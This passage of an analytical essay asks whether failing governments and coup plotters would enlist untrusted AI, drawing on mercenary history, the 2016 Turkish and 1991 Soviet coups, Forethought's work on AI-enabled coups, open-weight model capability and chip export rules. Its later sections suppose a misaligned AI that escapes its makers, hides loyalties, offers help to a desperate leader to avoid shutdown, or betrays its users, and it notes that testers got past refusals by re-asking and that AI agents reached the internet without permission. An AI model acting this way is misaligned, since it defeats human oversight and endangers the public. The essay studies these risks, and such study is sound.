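| Touadéra, Central African Republic, 2018 | Wagner | Controlled little beyond the capital | Won a third term in 2025 |
| Goïta, Mali, 2021 | Wagner | Rebels strong, capital not besieged | In power in late 2026, under blockade |

Strasser is the only one of these leaders who was clearly close to ruin when he signed. Most of the others were weak, ambitious or losing slowly. The list also leaves out besieged governments that looked for other help or refused to hire. When rebels closed in on Liberia's capital in 1990, President Samuel Doe's army welcomed troops from neighbouring states, but a rebel faction still killed him. In 2018, three years before the Taliban took Kabul, Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, publicly rejected a proposal to bring in private contractors. Nobody seems to have counted such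 governments, and without that count, a handful of famous contracts cannot show whether a government near defeat is more likely to hire than a secure one.

Some desperate groups tried to hire foreigners but got little help. In 1975 the FNLA, a movement losing Angola's first civil war, hired recruits who included two London street sweepers, and the movement collapsed within months. Foday Sankoh, the leader of Sierra Leone's rebels, hired at least two Belgians in June 1996, but they left after three days because his forces were so disorganised. Executive Outcomes worked only for recognised governments, so rebels could not hire it. Any group could download an open-weight model, but it would still need competent people to run it.

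Secure governments also hire private forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, has relied on private firms to run its air defences and train its forces, according to Brookings (2016). Herbert Howe's book *Ambiguous Order* offers an explanation that does not depend on being besieged. Africa had some ninety military coups after 1963, and many rulers deliberately kept their armies loyal at the expense of their ability to fight, which left those armies unable to deal with a serious rebellion. A ruler in this position might prefer foreigners because they have no local following and would find it hard to govern. He might see the same advantage in an AI, which has no clan, regiment or relatives who might replace him, and he could reach that view long before rebels neared the capital.

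## Coup plotters whose attempt is failing

If facing ruin makes people enlist untrusted AI, coup plotters whose attempt is failing should be among the most likely to do so. They have already committed a crime for which they could lose their lives or their freedom. They also usually have only a night or a few days to look for help, whereas a government under siege may have months.

### Choosing the winning side

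In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why some coups succeed and others fail, using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that soldiers try to join whichever side they expect the rest of the army to join, and rarely choose a side because they agree with it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of coordination games like this one, "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

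Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer values backing the winner at 1, whichever side wins, staying loyal to a government that falls at −2, and joining a coup that fails at −5. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of winning, joining is worth 6p − 5 and staying loyal is worth 1 − 3p, so he joins if p is above two-thirds. An officer who puts the chance at 70% joins and one who puts it at 60% does not, whatever either of them thinks of the government. Since the other officers are making similar calculations, one convincing broadcast can move much of the army in an hour, which is why coups seldom end in a compromise.

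About half of all coup attempts succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, as well as 281 conspiracies. Another widely used dataset, introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale 2018) reports from Singh's data that generals succeeded in almost 70% of their attempts, majors and colonels in just over 40%, and lower ranks in under 30%.

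Powell and Thyne code each attempt only as a success or a failure, so these figures do not show what happens to plotters who fail. Individual cases suggest that the penalty is often severe but varies. The Turkish colonel Talat Aydemir survived giving up a coup in February 1962, but the state executed him after he tried again in May 1963. After the attempt of July 2016, Turkey arrested 151 of its 358 generals and admirals.

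The penalty also differs among the conspirators. A conscript who hands over his rifle can say he thought he was on an exercise, but an officer who has kidnapped the head of the army cannot. As an attempt weakens, followers therefore gain by leaving, while ringleaders gain little by stopping. The ringleaders are in the same position as the leader in the earlier formula whose enemies will kill him after even a modest defeat, but they still need their followers to carry out whatever they decide to do next.

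### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters had reason to feel desperate before they started. Hale writes that a military council was due to meet in early August and that as many as 130 generals faced dismissal. At least one plotter worked in the office that would have had this information. Another left a letter asking his wife to forgive him and explaining that the council would otherwise "have blown all our heads off". The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* reports that the government was also preparing arrests.

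The government blamed the network of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in Pennsylvania, who denied involvement. Hale thinks Gülen's followers probably played a central part and that other discontented officers joined them. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking the Narrative of Turkey's July 15 Events* claims that the affair was an intelligence operation disguised as a coup. A 2025 rebuttal in the same journal notes that one forecast had ranked Turkey 11th among the countries most likely to see a failed coup in 2016. Hale also found that interrogations had produced no evidence that the coup was staged.

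The plotters meant to strike in the early hours of 16 July. On the afternoon of the 15th an officer warned the intelligence service, and when the plotters realised this they moved the start up to that evening, when the streets were full. Shortly before 9 p.m. they seized General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, whom they expected to lead the coup, but he refused.

From 9.15 p.m. some of the officers in Istanbul coordinated through a group chat. The investigative organisation Bellingcat analysed the messages using a translation by @trbrtc and @hasavrat, *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016). The officers sounded confident at first. By 9.45 soldiers had blocked a Bosphorus bridge. At 10.06 a major reported that most of the city's deputy police chiefs were obeying, and at 10.36 a colonel was planning the troops' meals for the next day.

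At about 11 p.m. the prime minister went on television and called the operation an insurrection. Half an hour later the plotters forced a newsreader to announce that the armed forces had taken power, without naming any of the plotters. Just after midnight President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, speaking on television through a journalist's phone, called people into the streets. As crowds gathered, the officers in the chat asked for reinforcements and helicopters, and a major told units to fire warning shots and then shoot at any crowd that kept advancing.

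At 2.15 a.m. a team finally set out to seize Erdoğan at his holiday hotel, but arrived about an hour and a half after he had left. At 2.40 rebel aircraft bombed parliament while about 100 of its members were inside. Tank crews in Istanbul began surrendering around 6 a.m. One colonel in the plotters' chat asked whether they should escape, and another officer replied, "The choice is yours". Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, count 240 dead among civilians, police and loyal soldiers.

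Esen and Gumuscu write that the plotters stepped up their attacks as resistance in the streets grew. Some of the later attacks were delayed rather than escalatory, since the plotters had always meant to capture the president. Hale sees much of the action as disorganised, and calls the attack on parliament pointless because the coup had clearly failed by then. He thinks the plotters should have called off the coup before midnight and fled abroad. The chat is better evidence of escalation, because the talk of shooting follows the arrival of the crowds, but it covers only one group of officers and its later messages have no times.

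### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union on 19 August 1991 included its vice-president, prime minister, defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, the security service. They expected to lose their posts. President Mikhail Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty that would give the Soviet republics much more power. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, later wrote that the KGB had listened in while he and Gorbachev agreed to replace several of these men.

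On 18 August the plotters confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea after he refused to approve a state of emergency. At about 6 a.m. the next day, state media announced that he was ill and that the plotters had taken charge. Tanks drove into Moscow, but nobody arrested Yeltsin, and he reached the Russian parliament. At around midday he read an appeal from the top of a tank. At a press conference that afternoon, the vice-president's hands were visibly trembling on television. By evening a few tank crews had gone over to Yeltsin.

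On 20 August tens of thousands of people surrounded the parliament, and the plotters prepared to storm it that night. Soon after midnight three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The assault did not take place. On the morning of 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and several of the plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev. The attempt had lasted about 50 hours.

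Officers of the KGB unit that was to lead the assault later said they had refused to take part. They had good reason to say so once Yeltsin had won, and it is unclear whether they ever received a final order. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's explanation that the plotters cancelled the attack because they became almost certain their troops would disobey. The plotters had much more force than Yeltsin, but his side had persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers.

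### Why one group escalated

Expected punishment does not explain the difference well. Soviet law allowed the death penalty for treason, while Turkey had abolished it in 2004, yet it was the Turkish plotters who kept attacking. The Russian parliament amnestied the Moscow plotters in 1994, but they could not have counted on that. They may have hoped Gorbachev would forgive them, since they flew to see him. The Turkish plotters had nobody comparable to approach.

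Other cases also weaken the link between harsh punishment and escalation.

| Attempt | Worst punishment plotters could expect | What they did as it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, February 1936 | Death | Gave up on the fourth day |
| Berlin, July 1944 | Death | Kept claiming to have the army's support |
| Ankara, February 1962 | Death | Backed down |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Death | Cancelled the assault and withdrew |
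| Turkey, July 2016 | Life in prison | Attacked more targets, then surrendered |

Orbach, who has studied the Tokyo and Berlin attempts, notes that the young officers in Tokyo surrendered although they would probably face a firing squad. They revered the emperor, who had personally ordered the army to crush them. Orbach argues from this case that Singh underrates ideology, and objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. The Tokyo case shows that beliefs can restrain plotters who have nothing left to lose. Even the Turkish plotters surrendered in the morning instead of starting a civil war.

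The Moscow plotters' doubts mattered, but the Turkish plotters also had reason to doubt after Akar and the other captured commanders refused to help them. The clearest difference is how many people each group needed for its next step. The Moscow plotters needed hundreds of soldiers willing to push through a crowd and kill people at close range, while the Turkish plotters needed only a few willing crews for their aircraft. Many Turkish conscripts fired into the air that same night, and some gave their weapons to the protesters. The comparison is imperfect, because the aircrews were probably more committed to the coup than the conscripts, some of whom apparently thought they were on an exercise. Still, it suggests that failing plotters escalate where they can do so without needing many people to agree.

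### AI in place of supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, and that advanced AI could replace these people, so that one person could seize power without any human supporters. The analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, well beyond the systems that existed at the time.

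Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. The simplest is that a government or army might replace its staff with AI systems that obey one leader. A head of state could push for this openly, and a war or emergency would make it easier by reducing scrutiny. AI systems could also appear to serve the public or the army while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive of the company that makes them, who could have one generation of AI build the same secret loyalty into the next. Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain an advantage over everyone who might stop them.

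The factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a loyalty in a model that outside auditors with weaker systems could not find. Forethought recommends that several independent companies supply a country's military AI, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

Most of Forethought's analysis concerns people who already hold high office and plan the seizure with AI they trust. It expects that many of them would act only if they had an easy opportunity, so its typical coup-maker is in a strong position. It says that people may stage a coup with a misaligned AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI might later seize power itself. It also thinks people are less likely to use an AI that is obviously misaligned. It does not discuss plotters who have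 doubts about a system but are desperate enough to use it anyway.

### Turning to an untrusted AI midway

The first obstacle to enlisting an AI during a failing coup is time. Turkey's 2016 attempt lasted about nine hours after the plotters seized the military chief, Hulusi Akar, and South Korea's martial law of December 2024 lasted only about six. Forethought estimates that a sufficiently advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. But planning alone would not have saved the Turkish plotters, who lacked willing soldiers and respected commanders. By the time they could see they were losing, the president was on television and loyal generals were denouncing them.

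If an army already relied on AI to run its weapons, rebel officers could give an AI real power within minutes by putting it in charge of what they controlled. Most of the danger would then come from the earlier decision to connect the weapons to AI, which a secure government would probably have made. If the weapons were not connected to AI, an AI could only advise the failing plotters and help them persuade others. It might make the coup look more successful than it was, but officers who suspected forgery would trust commanders they knew. Waverers who learned that the plotters were relying on an AI might also conclude that the plotters had run out of human support.

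Like an officer in Singh's account, the AI might prefer the winning side and report the plotters to the government. It would have more reason to stay with the plotters if it expected the government to shut it down.

In the model of enlistment, where a ringleader enlists the AI only if c < (w − s)/k, the risk he will accept depends heavily on how much worse he thinks betrayal by the AI would be than defeat. Suppose the AI could raise his chance of success from 2% to 5%. He accepts a chance of betrayal of up to 30% if he thinks betrayal would be hardly worse than defeat (k = 0.1), but only up to 3% if he thinks it would be much worse (k = 1). Both figures assume he has no better option. A chance of escape, like that of the eight Turkish soldiers who fled to Greece by helicopter on the morning after the coup attempt, would make the gamble less attractive.

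However, a collapsing conspiracy may be less cautious than its average member, because the decision to hand weapons to an AI might depend on the most reckless plotter. The Turkish officers were still exchanging phone numbers during the attempt, and one admitted in the chat that he did not know the overall plan. In such confusion, nobody could stop a single officer with access to weapons from giving an AI control of them.

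Plotters have more time if the attempt fails only in part. In July 1936 Spanish officers failed to take Madrid and Barcelona but held other cities and Spanish Morocco, where their best troops were stranded. Within about a week their envoys had persuaded Hitler to send transport aircraft, and the failed coup became a civil war that lasted nearly three years. Germany's interests were known, so accepting its help took less trust than accepting an AI's would. But the case shows that failing plotters may seek a powerful outside ally when they have territory and a few weeks to use its help.

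Desperate plotters may also have time to plan. The Turkish officers apparently expected the August dismissals some time before they moved. They had to recruit widely, and this exposed them when an officer who had once belonged to their network warned the intelligence service. An AI would let plotters recruit fewer people. Officers who expect a purge therefore have a stronger reason to enlist an untrusted AI while planning a coup than after it has started to fail.

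## Could a desperate actor get AI that changes the outcome?

Premise 3 requires that a desperate actor can get a capable AI system and that the system can change the result of the fight. The actor could download an open-weight model, buy access from a company, steal a model or get help from a friendly state. Hypothetically, an AI could also offer its help.

### Models anyone can download

A leader can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that companies and governments can adapt and run on their own systems. The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, which only their makers can run. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

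The best open models trailed the best models overall by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares the leading public models on 3 December.

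An AI's hacking skill matters more to a losing side than its general ability, because a cyberattack needs no factory. The UK AI Security Institute measured hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

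| Published in 2026 | Measured by | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| May | CAISI, in Digital Watch | General | About 8 months |
| July | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models, and partly because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka notes that the companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

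In hacking, open models' lag behind closed ones had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in closed ones. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. If a lag of six or seven months persisted, open models would match the hacking skills of November 2026's closed models by about June 2027.

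Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from helping with attacks. Governments could try to prevent the release of dangerous open models, but the White House's voluntary review of new models does not cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

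### The computers to run them

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.4 terabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip has 144 gigabytes and Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. One copy would therefore need at least ten Huawei chips or five Nvidia chips, plus extra memory for the documents it is working on. A small government could probably find that many chips. An armed group could use a smaller model, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the frontier within about a year.

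Running many copies takes more chips, and the United States restricts their sale. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has extended the restrictions to chips used remotely. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop customers from getting round the existing limits by renting computers in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from 22 restricted countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips and names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists the Central African Republic, where Wagner propped up the government.

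National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule looks at who ultimately owns the customer and covers access through intermediaries, which makes it harder to evade with front companies. A chip supplier must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. But chips have got past earlier limits. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions continued claims of black-market sales and the recent discovery of advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre used by China Telecom.

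The threshold applies only to computing power that data centres provide. The same rule restores licence requirements for advanced chips shipped to the 22 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a company from one of these countries could still rent computing power from a data centre abroad that stayed below the threshold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3. Other sanctions may forbid the rental, and the data centre's owner could end it at any time. The remote-access limit mainly targets Chinese companies that rent far more computing power to build and serve models.

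Chip limits may therefore affect desperate actors mostly by slowing the companies whose models they would download. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the chip shortage, combined with tighter defences against distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), could widen the open models' lag to nine months. This projection cannot be checked against Raschka's 93 days, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the new rule took effect.

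### Buying, stealing or borrowing a model

The strongest models are sold only as a service that runs on the seller's computers. All eight models listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) are closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words). Price is not an obstacle, since the $2 million a month that Sierra Leone promised Executive Outcomes would buy 50 billion of these tokens each month. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations it has vetted.

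A customer could give such a model real power by connecting it to his networks, but the seller could monitor it and cut off service mid-battle. To do so, the seller would first have to recognise the customer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. They had claimed to be security testers and split the attacks into harmless-looking tasks. A few intrusions succeeded before Anthropic closed the accounts. A ministry's requests for help with troop movements or fuel supplies might look even more ordinary.

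Someone who stole the model would avoid this supervision. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take only about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Getting into the company's systems is harder, and requires skilled hackers or an employee willing to help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to protect the most capable models from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), and counts employees among the threats.

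North Korea has hackers who might manage to steal a frontier model's weights, but most regimes close to collapse probably do not, and they would still need chips to run the model. There is no well-documented case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights and using them in a war. The November rule removed an American export control specific to advanced model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced that control, and thieves were already breaking the law, so removing it probably changes little for them.

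A patron state could supply everything at once, including chips, engineers and the model. It might run the AI in its own data centres and send its client only targets and plans, or connect the AI directly to the client's air defences. The client would need to offer something in return, such as territory, minerals or votes at the United Nations. The patron could stop the arrangement at any time, and a stronger government could pressure it into doing so. Russia's support for Mali shows that a patron's help can reach a besieged government, but there is no public case of a patron giving a client frontier AI with authority over the client's forces.

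The client would also risk betrayal by the AI and by the patron. A patron that would not trust the AI with its own weapons might be willing to try it on the client's.

### An AI that offers its help

The fifth route is hypothetical. A misaligned AI that had escaped its makers, or could send messages without their knowledge, would contact a leader in trouble and offer a deal. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in July 2026, but they were looking for answers to a test, and nothing suggests they were also looking for allies.

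The AI would need somewhere to run and a way to convince the leader that it was what it claimed to be. He might reasonably suspect a swindler or the enemy's intelligence service. It could prove it was useful, perhaps by sending him the enemy's real plans, but a hostile service could do the same to win his confidence. The AI's makers would have the best chance of stopping the offer by monitoring the AI and preventing its escape. If it did escape, foreign governments could try to find and shut down the computers it was running on.

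### What software can change in a war

Public accounts of AI in recent wars are incomplete, and many come from armies and companies with a reason to advertise it. In Gaza, Israel's army used software that proposed buildings and people as targets faster than its analysts could. Drone makers in Ukraine have added image recognition, which lets a drone follow its target over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred drones from lorries near Russian air bases. Its security service said software could take over if the pilots lost the signal.

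None of this clearly decided a war. Israel already controlled the air over Gaza, and Hamas still existed when a ceasefire began in October 2025. The raid on the air bases damaged bombers that Russia no longer makes, but Russian missile attacks continued. In Ukraine, each army copied the other's improvements, and the front moved slowly throughout 2025. The Israeli and Ukrainian systems also did narrow jobs, and neither government adopted them as a last resort despite doubting the systems' loyalty.

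The evidence does not cleanly separate the effects of software from those of aircraft, drones and shells, but each depends on the other. In an invented example, an army launches 1,000 drones a day and a quarter of them hit something. Software that doubles the hit rate adds 250 hits a day, as many as another 1,000 drones would. If the army has only 20 drones left, the same software adds only five hits a day. AI would help a losing side most while it still had forces to use, probably before its leaders thought they were facing ruin.

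Some uses of AI depend less on the forces that remain. An AI could translate intercepted messages, look for patterns in the enemy's movements or plan a retreat within days, if the government still had communications and officers to act on its advice. Cyberattacks might also be quick and cheap. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Open models help defenders too, and Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July intrusion.

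Longer attacks are still hard for open models. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, up to step 11 and then stalled. A full attempt cost only about $46, so a government could afford thousands. But the simulated network lacked the defenders that real military networks have. Even a successful attack on the enemy's power grid might not stop soldiers already outside the capital.

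Building new weapons and holding territory take much more than software. An AI might design a better drone overnight, but building it would still require motors, explosives and batteries. An AI also cannot hold a town without soldiers or a large stock of machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe more extreme possibilities, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. They suggest that a country with sole possession of AI far beyond human ability could overwhelm its rivals. A regime that had downloaded its AI would not have sole possession, because its enemy could download the same file. The enemy would probably also have more chips to run it on.

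How a desperate actor's AI compares with its enemy's therefore matters more than how it compares with the frontier. A three-month lag hardly matters against rebels who have no AI, but it could be serious against a government that buys the newest models. In Sierra Leone, fewer than 200 foreign soldiers helped to break the siege of Freetown, which shows that a small force can change a local war. An AI would be most likely to have a similar effect in a small war, helping a government that still had aircraft, radios and some loyal troops. A government that had lost these could still get a capable AI, but the AI would have little to direct. Premise 3 is well supported in claiming that a desperate actor could get capable AI, but it is much less certain that the AI would change the outcome.

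### What a weak host can offer

Another objection is that a losing government or rebel group hosting an AI would add very little to its power if it turned against humanity, because the group would have few chips, little money and a shrinking army. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on how capable a country's AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A host with 750 chips would have less than a hundredth of the computing power of a company with 100,000 similar ones. If companies and stronger governments had reliable AI systems of their own, they could probably outproduce and outthink the host and its AI.

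This is a good reason to doubt that an AI allied with a weak state could defeat the rest of the world. But it doesn't weaken the leader's reason for accepting help, because he only wants to survive a local war.

If an AI escaped from an American company, allied with North Korea and sincerely shared its rulers' aims, the rulers would have nothing to fear from it, and other countries would face a familiar kind of conflict with a better-armed enemy. Betrayal becomes a danger if the AI is instead using North Korea to pursue its own aims, which might not require North Korea to win anything.

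Even a weak state can offer an AI computers, legal shelter and weapons. Foreign police cannot enter the state's data centres without permission. Its ministries can buy equipment, open bank accounts and sign contracts, and its diplomats can deny that the AI is there. A state with nuclear weapons could deter other countries from bombing the data centres. This support might be enough for an AI whose immediate aim was to avoid being shut down while it looked for better partners. It would be worth less if the AI's makers already had much stronger models, because the AI's value to any new partner would then be falling.

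A weak host is also easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, by cyberattack or by striking data centres. A small regime without nuclear weapons could do little to prevent this, although a strike would achieve less if copies of the AI were running elsewhere.

A government on the edge of defeat would be a poor host for an escaped AI even if nobody bombed it, because the soldiers who took the capital would take the computers too. An AI with a choice of hosts would do better in an isolated state whose rulers were firmly in power, such as North Korea. It would have reason to approach a losing government only if it had no better option or thought its help would keep that government in power.

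## Last orders and the people who refuse them

A leader needs other people to carry out his order to enlist the AI, and Premise 4 assumes that none of them would stop him. But people who serve a leader facing ruin can often see that he may be gone within weeks, and some have refused his orders, delayed them or only pretended to obey.

Leaders near the end give orders for two reasons. Some gamble for resurrection, trying to win even when victory is unlikely, as Germany did with its submarine campaign in 1917. Others expect to lose and give doomsday orders to keep something from the enemy, punish somebody or destroy what they cannot have.

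### Destroying what the leader is about to lose

By the middle of March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine and the Soviet army was less than 80 kilometres from Berlin. On 19 March, in what historians call the Nero Decree, Hitler ordered the army and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, to destroy all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy could use. The stated reason was military, and retreating armies have often wrecked bridges and factories. But the Allies could finish the war without German factories, and German civilians would need power, water and trains to survive after it.

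Ten days later Speer, the armaments minister, drafted a letter to Hitler in which he recalled Hitler saying that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, and that nobody need worry about what Germans required to survive, because they had proved to be the weaker people. Speer produced the letter at his trial, and the evidence for the remark is his own account. If he reported it accurately, the decree was partly a punishment of the Germans themselves.

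Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells is a more mixed case. In January and February 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells as the American-led coalition drove them out, and firefighters did not cap the last one until November. Before the invasion Iraq had accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and taking some from a field that crossed the border, so the fires punished an old rival and denied it the oil. But the smoke also hid Iraqi troops from aircraft, and Saddam had threatened months earlier to burn the fields if attacked. He was losing Kuwait but not Iraq, so the order did him little harm and did not mean that he expected to fall.

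The doomsday motive could lead someone to release an AI he does not expect to control. The earlier model mostly treats betrayal as worse for the leader than ordinary defeat, but a leader who wants his enemies to suffer may prefer it. As an invented example, let defeat be worth 0 to him, keeping power 1, and an AI running loose among his enemies 0.3. If he has a 2% chance of keeping power with or without the AI, and sees a 50% chance that it will run loose among his enemies, enlisting it is worth 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 to him, compared with 0.02 without it. Enlisting the AI is worth more to him if he trusts it less, so a warning that would deter a gambler would encourage him.

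A losing leader might remove the AI's safeguards, give it money and network access, and copy it to computers abroad instead of putting it in charge of his army. Releasing a model that anyone can already download would add little danger, so the worry mainly concerns a leader who has a stolen frontier model or can give an AI weapons it could not otherwise get.

No leader is publicly known to have planned this, and the historical support is thin. Hitler decreed the destruction of his own country in 1945 but never used his nerve gas on the Allies, and many beaten rulers, such as Assad, leave. The decree shows that a leader can still want to destroy after losing hope of winning, but not how often this happens.

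### Speer, the Gauleiters and the bridges

Surviving documents support part of Speer's account of how he blocked the decree. In a memorandum that reached Hitler just before the decree, he predicted that the war economy would collapse within four to eight weeks and argued against demolishing what civilians would need. He then travelled to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and other areas to persuade Gauleiters, generals and factory managers not to comply. On 30 March Hitler signed an order that put Speer's ministry in charge of demolishing industry and let it "paralyse" plants instead of destroying them, by removing and hiding essential parts. The Nuremberg judges treated his resistance as mitigating when they sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

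Speer also had an argument that a loyal Nazi could accept. In 1944 he told officials that Germany would soon recapture the territory it was losing, so they should disable the factories there rather than blow them up. Anyone who objected would have had to admit that the war was lost.

Other parts of Speer's story are more doubtful. He claimed he had planned to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the bunker's ventilation, but there is little evidence for this beyond his own testimony. The historian Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to another Speer memorandum, dated 18 March 1945, which urged Hitler to gather every available soldier on the Rhine and the Oder and hold out for several more weeks. So Speer was trying to save the factories while also proposing to prolong the fighting.

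Speer's memoirs probably exaggerate his role. Managers and workers hid explosives because they expected to need their factories after the war, and mayors and officers had similar reasons to ignore Hitler's demolition decree. American troops encircled the Ruhr on 1 April, less than two weeks after Hitler issued it. The decree would probably have failed in many places even without Speer, although the order of 30 March gave local people some legal cover.

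The army obeyed more often. It kept blowing up bridges until the last days of the war, including many in Berlin. In March, Hitler had four officers shot after the Americans captured a bridge at Remagen intact, which gave others a strong reason not to hesitate. On 16 April, the day before American troops took Düsseldorf, the regime executed five men who had tried to surrender the city without a fight.

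### Paris and Warsaw

On 23 August 1944 Hitler ordered General Dietrich von Choltitz, who commanded the German garrison of Paris, not to let the city fall into enemy hands except as a field of ruins. Choltitz surrendered two days later with the city largely undamaged. In his memoirs he claimed to have saved Paris because he saw no military purpose in destroying it and had concluded that Hitler was insane.

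The record shows that Dietrich von Choltitz accepted a truce with the French Resistance, which the Swedish consul general, Raoul Nordling, had helped arrange, and that he did not carry out Hitler's order to destroy Paris. But he had only about 20,000 men, many of them poor troops, and too little time or explosive to wreck a large city. The Resistance already held many of the streets. He probably could have destroyed some of the bridges, so his restraint mattered, though less than he claimed.

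Conscience is a doubtful explanation of what Choltitz did. British intelligence secretly recorded him in captivity telling another general that he had fully carried out an order to kill Jews. He also knew he would be the Allies' prisoner within days, and destroying Paris would have made his captivity much worse. German airmen, who did not expect to be captured in the city, bombed Paris on the night after it fell and killed about 200 people.

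German forces in Warsaw obeyed a similar order. Polish resistance fighters rose against the occupation on 1 August 1944. German forces killed between 150,000 and 180,000 civilians while crushing the uprising, then spent about three months burning and blasting what remained of the city. The Soviet army had stopped across the river and did not take Warsaw until January 1945, so the demolition squads had time to finish. Many of the men were from SS and police units that had already murdered civilians, and Nazi ideology treated Poles as inferior.

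### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled parliament and had been impeaching his officials and cutting his budgets. He was in serious political trouble but not clearly facing ruin, and he wanted to keep power, so the declaration was closer to a gamble than to a doomsday order. According to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025), he ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of parliament.

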